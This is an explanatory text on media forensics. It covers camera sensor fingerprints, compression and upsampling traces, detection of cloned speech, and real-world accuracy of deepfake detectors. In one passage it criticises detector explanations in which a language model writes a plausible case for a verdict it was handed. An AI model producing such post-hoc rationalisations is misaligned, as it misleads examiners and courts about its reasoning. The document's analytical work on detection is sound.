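In *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009), Goljan, Fridrich and Filler measured the method's error rates on more than a million Flickr pictures, taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At a score threshold of 60, the method missed about 2.4% of the pictures that came from the camera in question and wrongly matched about 2.4 in 100,000 that did not. A match was therefore about 40,000 times as probable for a picture the camera had taken as for one it had not. At that false-match rate, an examiner who searched all 6,896 cameras for the source of one picture would get a wrong match about one time in six. Chance alone would push scores above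 60 far less often than the test found, so most of the false matches probably had some other cause.

### False matches on newer cameras

Phones now merge several exposures, sharpen the result and blur backgrounds in software. This processing can leave the same faint marks in pictures from every phone of the same model, and software that matches pictures to cameras can mistake those marks for a sensor's own pattern.

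Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, repeated the Flickr test with 45 recent phone models and 25 camera models. They compared each camera's pattern with pictures other users had taken with the same model. The table shows some of the false positive rates at a threshold of 60. The last column gives the highest likelihood ratio a match could have if the rival hypothesis is that another camera of the same model took the picture.

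| Model | Wrong matches | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro Max | None found | Not measurable |
| iPhone 11 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12-megapixel pictures | 18.1% | 5.5 |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20-megapixel pictures | 27.4% | 3.6 |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40-megapixel pictures | None found | Not measurable |
| Nikon D780 | 38.5% | 2.6 |
| Fujifilm X-T30 | 99.2% | 1.0 |

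An examiner therefore could not use a match to tell one Fujifilm X-T30 from another. The X-T30 writes its serial number into each file, and the numbers differed, which rules out two Flickr users sharing a camera. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, since false matches often scored higher than the typical correct match. On the iPhone 11 Pro, the false matches involved only three phones, and most came from pictures taken in portrait mode, which blurs the background. For most other brands, Iuliani and colleagues found no single cause.

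Later work identified the sources of some of the shared marks. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) describes diagonal patterns common to many Galaxy phones and reports that raw images, which skip most of the phone's processing, avoid the false matches. It also cites earlier research in which Adobe's raw-conversion software left a shared pattern in pictures from professional cameras. Two such pictures can match because the photographers used the same editing program.

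Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, asked whether the individual pattern still exists underneath. They collected pictures from 30 recent iPhones, Galaxies and Pixels and compared only phones with the same model and software version. On iPhone 17 Pro Max phones running iOS 26.1, they had to raise the PCE threshold from 60 to 1,527 to hold wrong matches to 5%, and at that level the test matched only 11% of pictures to the phone that took them. The team then scored each picture by its PCE against the suspect phone minus its average PCE against the other phones in the group, to remove whatever the whole model shares. Correct matches rose to 94% on those iPhones, but only from 30% to 44% on one group of Galaxy S25 Ultras.

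The individual pattern therefore seems to survive, but the new score is not ready for casework. Each group had at most six phones, and a 5% rate of wrong matches caps the likelihood ratio at 20. The calculation also assumes that the phone that took the picture is among the candidates, where its high score lowers the scores of the other phones. In a real case, that phone may never have been seized, and the score of an innocent suspect's phone would then not be lowered in this way.

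### What a sensor match supports

A reliable match between the sensor noise in a file and that of a camera supports "genuine", and it is the only trace in this section that can identify one particular device. To make the comparison, the examiner needs the device itself or a set of pictures known to come from it. Recompression weakens the noise pattern, and after resizing or cropping the examiner has to search for the right scale and position. Video stabilisation shifts the pixel grid from frame to frame. Like a camera's signature, a match cannot rule out that the picture was taken of a screen.

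The pattern can also show that somebody altered part of a picture. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, treat a region that lacks the camera's pattern as forged. In the driver's edited photograph, the patch where Clean Up erased the passer-by should stand out this way if the copy is good enough. But the model above also predicts gaps in unaltered pictures, because I₀·K is close to zero wherever the scene is almost black. Overexposed areas also lack the pattern, because a pixel at its maximum value cannot record a variation.

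A forger can estimate a camera's noise pattern from pictures its owner has published and add it to someone else's picture to frame the owner. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, developed tests that can expose such forgeries.

### Colour interpolation, compression and file structure

Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. Software calculates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in a photograph are estimates. The simplest method takes an average. At a red pixel, for example:

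**green = (green above + green below + green left + green right) ÷ 4**

Real cameras use more complicated formulas, but these also make some pixels predictable from their neighbours in a pattern that repeats every two pixels. *Image Forgery Localization via Fine-Grained Analysis of CFA Artifacts* (Ferrara, Bianchi and colleagues, 2012) uses this pattern to separate original from forged regions, assuming that tampering removes it. *CHROMA* (2026) detects AI-generated images using a related trace, the way a camera's processing ties the three colour channels together.

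If the two-pixel pattern runs through the whole picture, that is evidence that the picture is genuine. If the pattern is missing from only one patch, that is evidence that the picture was altered. An examiner can conclude very little if it is missing everywhere, because ordinary shrinking blends neighbouring pixels and erases the pattern. The copy of the collision photograph that comes back from a social network will almost certainly have lost it.

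JPEG compression leaves a trace in the file. The software divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size set for that pattern. The file's header stores the 64 step sizes in a compression table. Camera makers and editing programs choose different tables, so an examiner can compare a file's table with those the claimed camera uses. Many products share tables, and anybody can save a file with a chosen one, so a match is only weak evidence that the file came straight from that camera, while a mismatch is stronger evidence that it didn't.

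Saving a picture twice with different tables also leaves gaps in the range of stored values. If the first save rounds values to multiples of 5 and the second to multiples of 3, then 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 become 0, 6, 9, 15 and 21, so 3, 12 and 18 rarely occur. A patch pasted in before the second save may have a different history and lack these gaps. Double compression alone proves only that somebody saved the picture again, as every platform does.

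The container is the structure that organises a file's contents, including the order of the sections, the thumbnail and the metadata fields. Editing programs and messaging apps rebuild it in their own way. For a video, an examiner can compare the sequence of internal blocks with that of a recording made on the same phone model. A match supports the claim that the file is native, but it is not direct evidence about the scene.

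An examiner needs well-matched reference files for the comparison. Loison and colleagues grouped files by resolution, lens, software version and the set of Exif fields present. Among the iPhone 17 Pro Max users who had enough pictures, 42 of the 48 resulting profiles belonged to a single user. A file that differs from one test shot may therefore come from the same model in another mode or with another software version. A forger can also copy a container. Horshack's pug picture was inside the structure of a real Nikon raw file, and the camera accepted it.

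### Periodic patterns from upsampling

A generator usually enlarges a small grid of numbers in stages. One common method, transposed convolution, puts zeros between the existing values and then slides a filter over the result to fill them in. A row of ones becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. If the filter adds each value to its two neighbours, the output alternates between 1 and 2, so a uniform input produces stripes. In two dimensions the stripes form a faint checkerboard. Training adjusts the filters to hide most of this pattern, but not all of it.

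The leftover pattern is invisible, but it shows in a Fourier spectrum, a chart of how strongly a picture varies at each spacing. A pattern that repeats exactly every eight pixels produces sharp peaks. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, credits Durall and colleagues with finding that enlargement distorts the spectra of pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator.

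Newer generators still produce these peaks. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) found them at spacings of 4, 8 or 16 pixels in pictures from systems including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux 1.1 Pro. They built a simple test that measures the energy at the eight-pixel peaks and set it to wrongly flag 5% of real photographs. It detected every picture from Flux 1.1 Pro, Leonardo AI and Midjourney and 98.5% of those from DALL·E 3, but only 54% from SDXL and 30% from Starry AI.

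All these pictures came straight from the generator without compression. An examiner will rarely get such clean results from a picture found online, because JPEG's 8 × 8 blocks produce their own peaks in the same places and resizing adds further periodic traces. Designers can also remove the cause of the generator's peaks. *EviDet* (2026) notes that a detector built around one fixed enlargement pattern gets worse when generators change their enlargement method or refine the picture more afterwards. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a trace that may last longer, a small rise in energy at the finest scale. This rise also appears in generators that do not insert zeros in their final enlargement, and the paper attributes it to the nonlinear functions that networks apply between layers.

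Spectral peaks are evidence that an image is synthetic, but a real photograph can also acquire them when it passes through a generative model. Mandelli and colleagues ran real photographs through an image model's encoder and decoder without generating anything new, and the copies had peaks too, though fainter ones. Strictly, the peaks show that a generative model's decoder produced the pixels. They don't show whether the model generated the scene in a disputed photograph or only re-saved a real one.

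### Decoder residue in diffusion images

Stable Diffusion and many other image generators finish by running a compressed picture through a decoder, which can produce only certain images. If an examiner compresses one of those images again with the model's encoder and decodes it, the image hardly changes. A camera photograph changes more, because cameras are not limited to images the decoder can produce.

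Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, measured this with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The score depends on how similar the lists are for the picture and its copy:

**score = −log(1 − similarity of picture and copy)**

The score is higher when the two are more alike. Pandey tested 200 images from each generator against 200 matched real photographs, with the threshold set to allow 5% false positives.

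| Generator | Caught with its own decoder | Caught with a near-identical decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99% | 26% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95% | 16% |
| SDXL | 100% | 7% |

The SDXL row shows how precise the match must be. After the first SDXL decoder failed, Pandey found that the model's official release contained a second version with slightly different weights. A flag is 20 times as probable for an SDXL image as for a photograph with the right version, but only 1.4 times as probable with the wrong one. An examiner using the wrong one could easily have concluded that the picture did not come from SDXL.

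Decoder residue is therefore useful for testing a specific accusation ("this came from SDXL 1.0") but poor for finding an unknown source. Companies such as Midjourney and Adobe do not publish their decoders. OpenAI released one for DALL·E 3, but it detected only about a third of that generator's images. None of the eight decoders that Pandey tried detected more than 37% of the AI images in a collection from the web.

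Ordinary handling also erases the residue. A version that Pandey trained on photographs and their decoded copies lost between 19 and 27 percentage points of detection after one resize and re-save or a mild blur. An older method, which measures the change in pixels, wrongly flagged 48% of slightly blurred real photographs, because a soft picture has little detail to lose on the round trip. Like the spectral peaks, the residue supports a finding of "synthetic" only if the image is not a real photograph that someone has passed through the same model.

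### Vocoder and phase traces in cloned speech

Speech generators also use enlargement. Most first produce a coarse chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time, then use a network called a vocoder to expand it into a waveform. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated music, explains that the enlargement that causes checkerboards in pictures also produces faint, regularly spaced lines in the spectrum of a sound.

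Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, calculate where those lines should fall. An enlargement stage that receives f samples a second can leave tones at f and its multiples. The voice-cloning system OpenVoice produces 22,050 samples a second, and its last two stages each double the rate. The first of these receives 22,050 ÷ 4 = 5,512.5 samples a second, so a tone can appear at 5,512.5 Hz. CosyVoice2 produces 24,000 samples a second and builds its waveform from overlapping slices that start every four samples, which predicts a tone at 24,000 ÷ 4 = 6,000 Hz. An irregularity at an earlier stage predicts another at 10,000 Hz. Liu and Liu found narrow peaks close to both frequencies in the averaged spectrum of 200 CosyVoice2 recordings.

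An examiner can explain such a finding to a layperson, since few natural sounds hold a tone at exactly the frequency that a program's design predicts. But a traditional phone call removes all these tones because it carries nothing above 4,000 Hz. The wideband calls common on mobile networks carry nothing above 8,000 Hz, so they can keep the tone at 6,000 Hz but not the one at 10,000 Hz. The strength of the tones also varies between systems. Liu and Liu's detector combines the tones with broader measurements of the sound. When they tested it on generators it had not been trained on, its error rate ranged from 0.01% to 6.7%.

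Phase is another source of evidence. Any sound is a sum of simple waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where the wave starts. The compact description usually keeps only the strengths, so the vocoder has to make up the phases. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) links degraded phase to vocoders that do not model phase, and overly smooth spectra to an older family of synthesis systems. *FA-GAN* (2024) presents a vocoder designed to reduce both phase errors and enlargement tones, so these traces will probably fade as products improve. Echoes, background noise and re-recording through a loudspeaker also disturb phase in genuine speech.

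Some traces are visible in a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. *GRIDEX* (2026) lists smeared boundaries between vowels and consonants, weak high-frequency bands in vowels, and pauses without the random noise of a real room. All of these are evidence of synthetic speech, but noise-reduction software can also remove the noise from pauses in a real recording. Some neural audio codecs, which compress sound for storage or calls, also use transposed convolution to enlarge the signal, so a genuine voice that has passed through one may acquire the tones of a cloned voice.

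### Checks against the physical world

Compression and resizing barely affect the layout of a scene, so checks on it can still work on the stranger's screenshot of the collision. These checks rely on geometry, which has stricter rules than visual cues such as waxy skin or an overly perfect scene. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) recommends looking for those cues, but warns that professional photography and editing can produce the same look.

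In a scene lit by the sun alone, an examiner can draw a line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it. These lines must all meet at one point in the picture's plane, often outside the frame, or run parallel. If the lines for two cars meet in one place and the line for a pedestrian misses it by more than the measuring error, the pedestrian's shadow is inconsistent with that light. The rule fails under several street lamps, where each object has more than one shadow.

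An examiner can also check vanishing points. Parallel edges in the world, such as kerbs and rows of windows, converge towards one point in a photograph, and the edges of a car pasted in from another picture may converge elsewhere. The lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat shop window are also parallel in the real world, so they must share a vanishing point too. Wide-angle lenses bend straight lines, so the examiner has to correct for this first.

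An error in geometry is evidence that an image is altered or synthetic, but it doesn't show which. Correct geometry is only weak evidence that an image is genuine, because a good fake can have it too. Suppose a careful test finds a shadow error in 20% of synthetic street scenes and mistakenly finds one in 1% of real photographs. The test is 20 times as likely to find an error in a synthetic scene as in a real one, but a real scene is only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as a synthetic one (99% against 80%).

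In a video of a speaker, the examiner can compare the lips with the sound. People close their lips to say "p", "b" and "m", and at 25 frames a second the closure usually shows in at least one frame. Wireless microphones and streaming software often cause a constant delay between picture and sound in genuine recordings. Missing closures, or a delay that changes from sentence to sentence, suggest that somebody replaced the voice or reanimated the mouth. Either sign supports a finding of "altered" but cannot by itself show whether the voice or the face is false.

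Mains hum can help to date a sound recording. Electrical equipment hums at the frequency of the power grid, about 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and recorders often pick this up. The frequency drifts by a few hundredths of a hertz as supply and demand change, in the same way across the whole grid. If somebody has logged the grid's frequency, an examiner can look for the stretch of the log that matches the recording. A long enough match supports the claimed date, which is evidence that the recording is genuine.

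The hum can also reveal a cut. At 50 Hz, removing 2.005 seconds takes out 100.25 cycles, so the hum jumps by a quarter of a cycle at the join. Removing exactly two seconds leaves no jump, but the rest of the hum then runs two seconds ahead of the log. Telephone networks filter out such low sounds, and a battery-powered recorder in a field may pick up no hum. Someone could also play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and record it in an ordinary room. The hum would then give the date of that recording, not the date the speaker supposedly said the words.

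### Why learned detectors are hard to explain

Engineers train a learned detector on many real and synthetic files until its scores separate the two groups, rather than having it test for these traces one at a time. Liu and Liu's speech detector is unusually easy to interpret because it starts from measurements that people chose, including the strength of the sound at 23 predicted frequencies. Most detectors learn their own measurements. Pandey's trained version passes 6,144 numbers from DINOv3 for each picture through a small network. The score depends on combinations of these numbers, none of which stands for "shadow" or "checkerboard".

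Researchers can study such a detector by changing one thing in a file and seeing how the score changes. Mandelli and colleagues erased the spectral peaks from synthetic images. Their own simple test, which depends on the peaks, failed, and one learned detector detected about half as many of the images as before. Most of the other detectors they examined were hardly affected, although many experts had assumed that such programs rely on the peaks. They suggest that these detectors may have learned not to use the peaks because they were trained on compressed images.

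In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) examined what detectors built on foundation models rely on. They used a diffusion model to regenerate real photographs, which gave copies with the same content. The more noise they used, the more synthetic the detector rated the copy, even where the scene had not changed, so its rating did not depend on visible mistakes such as extra fingers. They also swapped bands of detail between the real and regenerated versions and found that the useful differences lay mostly in coarse and medium-scale variation. Resizing and JPEG compression leave much of this variation intact, which helps to explain why these detectors work better on shared pictures. But a juror cannot check statistical differences of this kind by looking at the picture.

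Detectors also disagree about genuine photographs that have been through an AI model. Passing photographs through one model's encoder and decoder raised the false positive rate of Cozzolino and colleagues' detector only from 2.1% to 4.5%. Pandey found that detectors trained on generated images flagged 15–25% of photographs reconstructed this way, while one trained on the reconstructions flagged 98%. A high score is evidence that an image is either synthetic or processed by AI. To tell which, the examiner has to know how the developers trained the detector.

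A detector can also give correct answers for the wrong reason. Pandey found that every real picture in a widely used test collection was exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 AI images was. A program could score almost perfectly on that collection by reading the width. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found a subtler dependence on the training images. A detector trained on one decoder's output did better on diffusion images, and one trained on a GAN's output did better on GAN images.

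Some newer tools print a written explanation beside the score, often mentioning lighting or shadows. An examiner should not mistake this text for the program's reasoning. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) reproduces a prompt used to produce such explanations. The prompt states whether the picture is real or fake, then asks the language model to analyze the evidence. A model trained on these examples learns to write a plausible case for a verdict that someone else has already reached.

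## How accurate are detectors of synthetic media outside the laboratory?

Detectors of synthetic media do not need a label, so in principle they could identify synthetic files that have lost their provenance records or watermarks. Researchers and companies often report accuracies of 97% or more, usually on files collected under controlled conditions, but detectors do much worse on files that have circulated online. A flag from one of the better detectors is still useful evidence that a file is synthetic, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that it is genuine.

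### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Many evaluations report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Most of the files came through social media or TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service for journalists. Seven people labelled them, mainly by tracing their sources and looking for signs of manipulation. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 on the data their developers had used, but from 0.43 to 0.63 on the new collection. The average fell by 48% for audio and 45% for images. The paper gives 50% for video, although its own table implies about 41%. Guessing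 gives an AUC of 0.5, so the audio detectors went from nearly perfect scores to being unable to tell real from fake.

Commercial detectors did better, and the table shows the best one for each medium. The false positive rates and likelihood ratios are estimates calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Chandra and colleagues report.

| Medium | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate (estimate) | Likelihood ratio of a flag (estimate) |
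|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | 21% | 4 |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 7% | 11 |
| Images | 82% | 71% | 1% | 60 |

Accuracy is highest for audio, but a flag is the strongest evidence when the item is an image, because the best image detector hardly ever flagged a genuine one. The published figures are rounded, so that detector's likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 40 to 120.

The audio result is probably too favourable. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the test partly compared detectors with other detectors. The collection was otherwise unusually hard, since people tend to submit files they cannot judge for themselves. It excluded images and videos without photorealistic faces, so these figures do not cover street scenes like the collision photograph.

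Retraining improved the open-source detectors. After Chandra and colleagues trained them on 60% of the collection, the best ones reached 75% accuracy on the remaining video and 86% on the remaining audio. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned one of the simple image detectors more carefully and raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%, one point below the best commercial product. Much of the commercial lead therefore seems to come from recent training data and careful tuning, and a company that stops updating its product will probably lose that lead.

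### Images from politics and the news

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos about politics that circulated between 2018 and September 2025. Reality Defender, a commercial tool, was the most accurate on images, at 93.5%. But 200 of the 232 images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored 86%. The published percentages imply that Reality Defender missed 11 of 199 fakes and flagged 4 of 32 genuine images, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of only about 8. Another tool, Is It AI, missed 24 fakes and flagged none of 31 genuine images. That is better for avoiding false accusations, but 31 images are too few to rule out a false positive rate of several per cent.

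None of the three commercial tools did better on video than calling every video fake. AI or Not flagged 83% of the fake videos but also 59% of the genuine ones, so its flag had a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Hive's tool missed two thirds of the fakes. Lin and colleagues describe this as a tendency to misclassify genuine videos, but the tool got 96 videos wrong and only 32 were genuine.

Hive's accuracy also varied widely between tests. Its image tool scored 84% on the political images, while *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a Hive model scored 98% on 630 human and AI artworks. Lin and colleagues report that several companies advertise accuracy above 98%, but four of the nine image tools they tested scored below 65%.

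A larger and more recent test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), has enough genuine photographs to measure false positives properly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues gathered 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated with news stories, false claims or advertising, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They included an AI image only if a creator's disclosure, an original photograph or a published investigation supported the label. They tested 24 programs, five of which appear in the table.

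| Program | AI images flagged | Photographs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag, in favour of "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general-purpose) | 60% | 1.6% | 38 | 2.5 |
| Kimi-K3 (general-purpose) | 57% | 3.1% | 18 | 2.3 |
| PE-518 (specialised) | 23% | 1.7% | 13 | 1.3 |
| B-Free (specialised) | 36% | 3.1% | 12 | 1.5 |
| FakeVLM (specialised) | 67% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.5 |

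The best performers were general-purpose AI models that answer questions about pictures and were not built as forensic tools. PE-518's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of fakes and genuine files judged correctly) fell from an average of 95% on eight older collections to 61% here. The genuine photographs came from credited sources, and none had to be cropped out of a social media post, so they were probably less damaged than the AI images. The programs might flag more genuine photographs as fake after reposting.

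The general-purpose models relied partly on surrounding text and logos. When Yu and colleagues cropped these out of 126 posts, the share of fakes the models caught fell by 13 percentage points on average, while the share caught by purely visual detectors rose by 5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a fake picture of a train, citing a visible Sora mark, but accepted it once the mark had been cropped out. Using such clues is sensible, but an examiner who has already considered the caption would count it twice by adding the model's verdict. Some of the fakes, and articles exposing them, may also have been in the models' training data.

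Small edits were the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues tested 20 edited pictures and their originals, and in 17 pairs most programs accepted both versions. In one case, reported by the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, someone had submitted a picture as evidence that a fire hazard outside a shop had been cleared, but two parked vehicles had been edited out of it. None of the 24 programs both accepted the original and flagged the edit. The driver's photograph with the erased passer-by has the same kind of edit, so a detector would probably miss the one change that might matter in court.

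### Video and cloned speech

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them AI-manipulated, on subjects such as crime, disasters and war. They re-encoded each video one to 20 times, using settings measured from real uploads to platforms including TikTok, WhatsApp and X. Some of the genuine footage has camera faults that resemble AI errors, such as a lens hunting for focus.

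At a false positive rate of 1%, the best of the 18 detectors tested, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 14, but it would miss about six fakes in seven. The detector with the highest AUC, D3, caught 74% of the fakes at its normal setting but wrongly flagged 44% of the genuine videos, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7. All 18 were research programs with public code, so commercial video detectors may do better.

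Results for speech are no better. Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight research detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent voice generators and voice converters. The best, AST-ASVspoof5, had an equal error rate of 29%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for a flag. Five of the eight were close to guessing or worse. No detector had an equal error rate below 41% on Seed-VC, which changes one person's recorded voice into another's.

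When Sharma and Wang added white noise to synthetic recordings but not real ones, the error rate of the speech detector AST-ASVspoof5 fell from 27% to 17%. They suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently, but the detector may have been responding to the noise itself. Other tests have similar flaws. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that one detector seemed to improve after heavy JPEG compression, partly because the real and AI images in a popular dataset came in different formats. Re-saving all the images the same way halved the apparent improvement.

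### Why detectors fail

Developers train a detector on output from the generators available at the time, and later generators leave different traces. Liu and colleagues separated this effect from compression and found that new generators and content alone lowered the AUC of Skyra-RL, one of the better video detectors, from 0.74 to 0.63. Chandra and colleagues found that two older video detectors averaged 21% lower accuracy on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models such as Sora, and that retraining cut the gap to about 5%. Lin and colleagues also tested three image detectors from an American defence research programme that had ended, and found that they missed between 82% and 99% of the fake political images. Retraining therefore works well against this cause of failure, but only after someone has collected examples from the new generator.

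Recompression erases the traces that many detectors rely on. In a test by Liu and colleagues, WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to near chance within five rounds of re-encoding. Sharma and Wang found that saving synthetic speech as a low-quality MP3 raised the best detector's error rate from 27% to 48%.

Compression can also make genuine files look fake, which is worse for an innocent person. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) measured this effect on two versions of a detector. Compression in WebP, a common web format, raised the scores of real photographs by 0.9 and 1.1 standard deviations and hardly changed those of AI images. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of untouched photographs, shifts of that size would raise the false positive rate to between 23% and 29%. The paper proposes a correction based on how compression affects real images. It nearly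 eliminates the shift for real photographs, but it lowers the scores of compressed AI images by about as much, so the detector misses more of them.

*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports the same kind of error in audio. Neural audio codecs caused detectors to misclassify more genuine recordings as fake. Detectors trained to treat codec traces as a sign of fakery were the worst affected.

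An examiner can limit the effect of this damage by looking for an earlier copy. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) notes that platforms do not disclose how they process uploads and that one image can exist online in several versions. The least damaged version is the best one to test, and a detector's error rates on clean files are a poor guide to its accuracy on the more damaged versions.

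Deliberate evasion is harder to measure. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes to quality defeated most open-source detectors, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which attackers defeated good detectors with changes designed to evade them. As with watermarks, an attacker can also test a fake on a public detector before posting it. Lin and colleagues found that extra blurring or compression made little difference to most detectors, but their files had already been through social media and many of the detectors already had low accuracy.

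Tests on exposed fakes probably understate the effect of evasion. Yu and colleagues needed evidence that an image was fake before including it, and Chandra and colleagues dropped every file they could not label. A fake good enough to escape exposure would therefore be missing from both tests.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector flags 90% of synthetic files and 5% of genuine ones. These rates are close to those of AI or Not on the political images, where it flagged 88% of the fakes and one of 32 genuine pictures. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. If 1% of the files checked are synthetic, a flag changes the odds that a file is synthetic from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

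If compression reduces the true positive rate to 60% and raises the false positive rate to 20%, the ratio of the two falls to 3, and a flagged file has only about a 3% chance of being synthetic.

| | Clean files | Compressed files |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among 100 synthetic files | 90 | 60 |
| Flags among 9,900 genuine files | 495 | 1,980 |
| Chance that a flagged file is synthetic | 15% | 3% |
| The same, if half of all files are synthetic | 95% | 75% |
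| Likelihood ratio of no flag, in favour of "genuine" | 9.5 | 2 |

The prior odds that a file is fake are hard to know outside the laboratory. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, estimates that half of widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. If that estimate is right, a detector's flag on a viral video is far stronger evidence of fakery than a flag on a holiday snapshot. Files offered in court are a different population. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That figure covers only challenges, so the share of exhibits that were fake could be higher or lower, but it gives no reason to assume even odds for an ordinary exhibit.

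Running several detectors adds limited evidence because their errors can overlap. Two detectors that each have a likelihood ratio of 18 give a combined ratio of 324 only if their errors are independent. Yu and colleagues found that at least three quarters of the programs in every category missed the same 96 of the 600 AI images. They also paired programs of different types and flagged an image when either program did. Pairing a visual detector with a general-purpose model improved balanced accuracy over the general-purpose model alone in only 35 of 80 pairs, because the extra false alarms often cancelled the gain from catching more AI images.

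### Can people do better?

*The Authentication Illusion*, a study by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University, tested how well the people who decide authenticity in court distinguish authentic media from AI-generated media. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance overall, performing at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text.

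Participants too often accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video as fake. A juror who made the same errors might believe a cloned voice and reject real footage of a crime, which would give a guilty defendant a liar's dividend. Legal training did not improve accuracy, and people were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

Scores below chance probably depend partly on which items the researchers chose, because guessing alone would not put a large group below 50%. With only 28 items, a few convincing fakes and odd-looking genuine videos could have a large effect. Still, Liu and colleagues got similar results with different videos. They showed 22 clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists, who caught 45% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 33% of the genuine clips. The specialists did no better than the students. A viewer's impression that a video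 is fake therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

People identify synthetic media more accurately when they can investigate it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts are at least 90% accurate, because a second check of a sample of their labels found less than 10% disagreement. This estimate may be too high, since two analysts can make the same mistake and the team left out files that nobody could settle. The analysts searched for originals, read fact-checks and compared clips with full-length recordings, whereas participants in the other two studies had only the file. Jurors are somewhere in between, because they also hear witnesses and see other exhibits.

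### The October 2026 panel

On 15 October 2026, a panel on deepfakes in Boston addressed the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which was considering a rule on AI fabrications. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that no scientific method will exist to detect them. Anderson also said that nobody can verify content universally because each company has its own watermarking system, and that these systems will improve but will not become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media.

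The experiments with viewers support Norder's claim well, but Anderson's prediction is more doubtful. The best program in Yu and colleagues' test caught 60% of circulated AI images with few false alarms, and Castaneda and colleagues greatly improved an old detector just by tuning it. But the best results for video and speech are already poor, and each new generator makes existing detectors less accurate. The evidence supports telling courts that a detector cannot settle the matter alone, but it does not show that detection will become impossible. Anderson's point about watermarks is also less true than it was, since OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID and Google's public detector can read marks from several companies.

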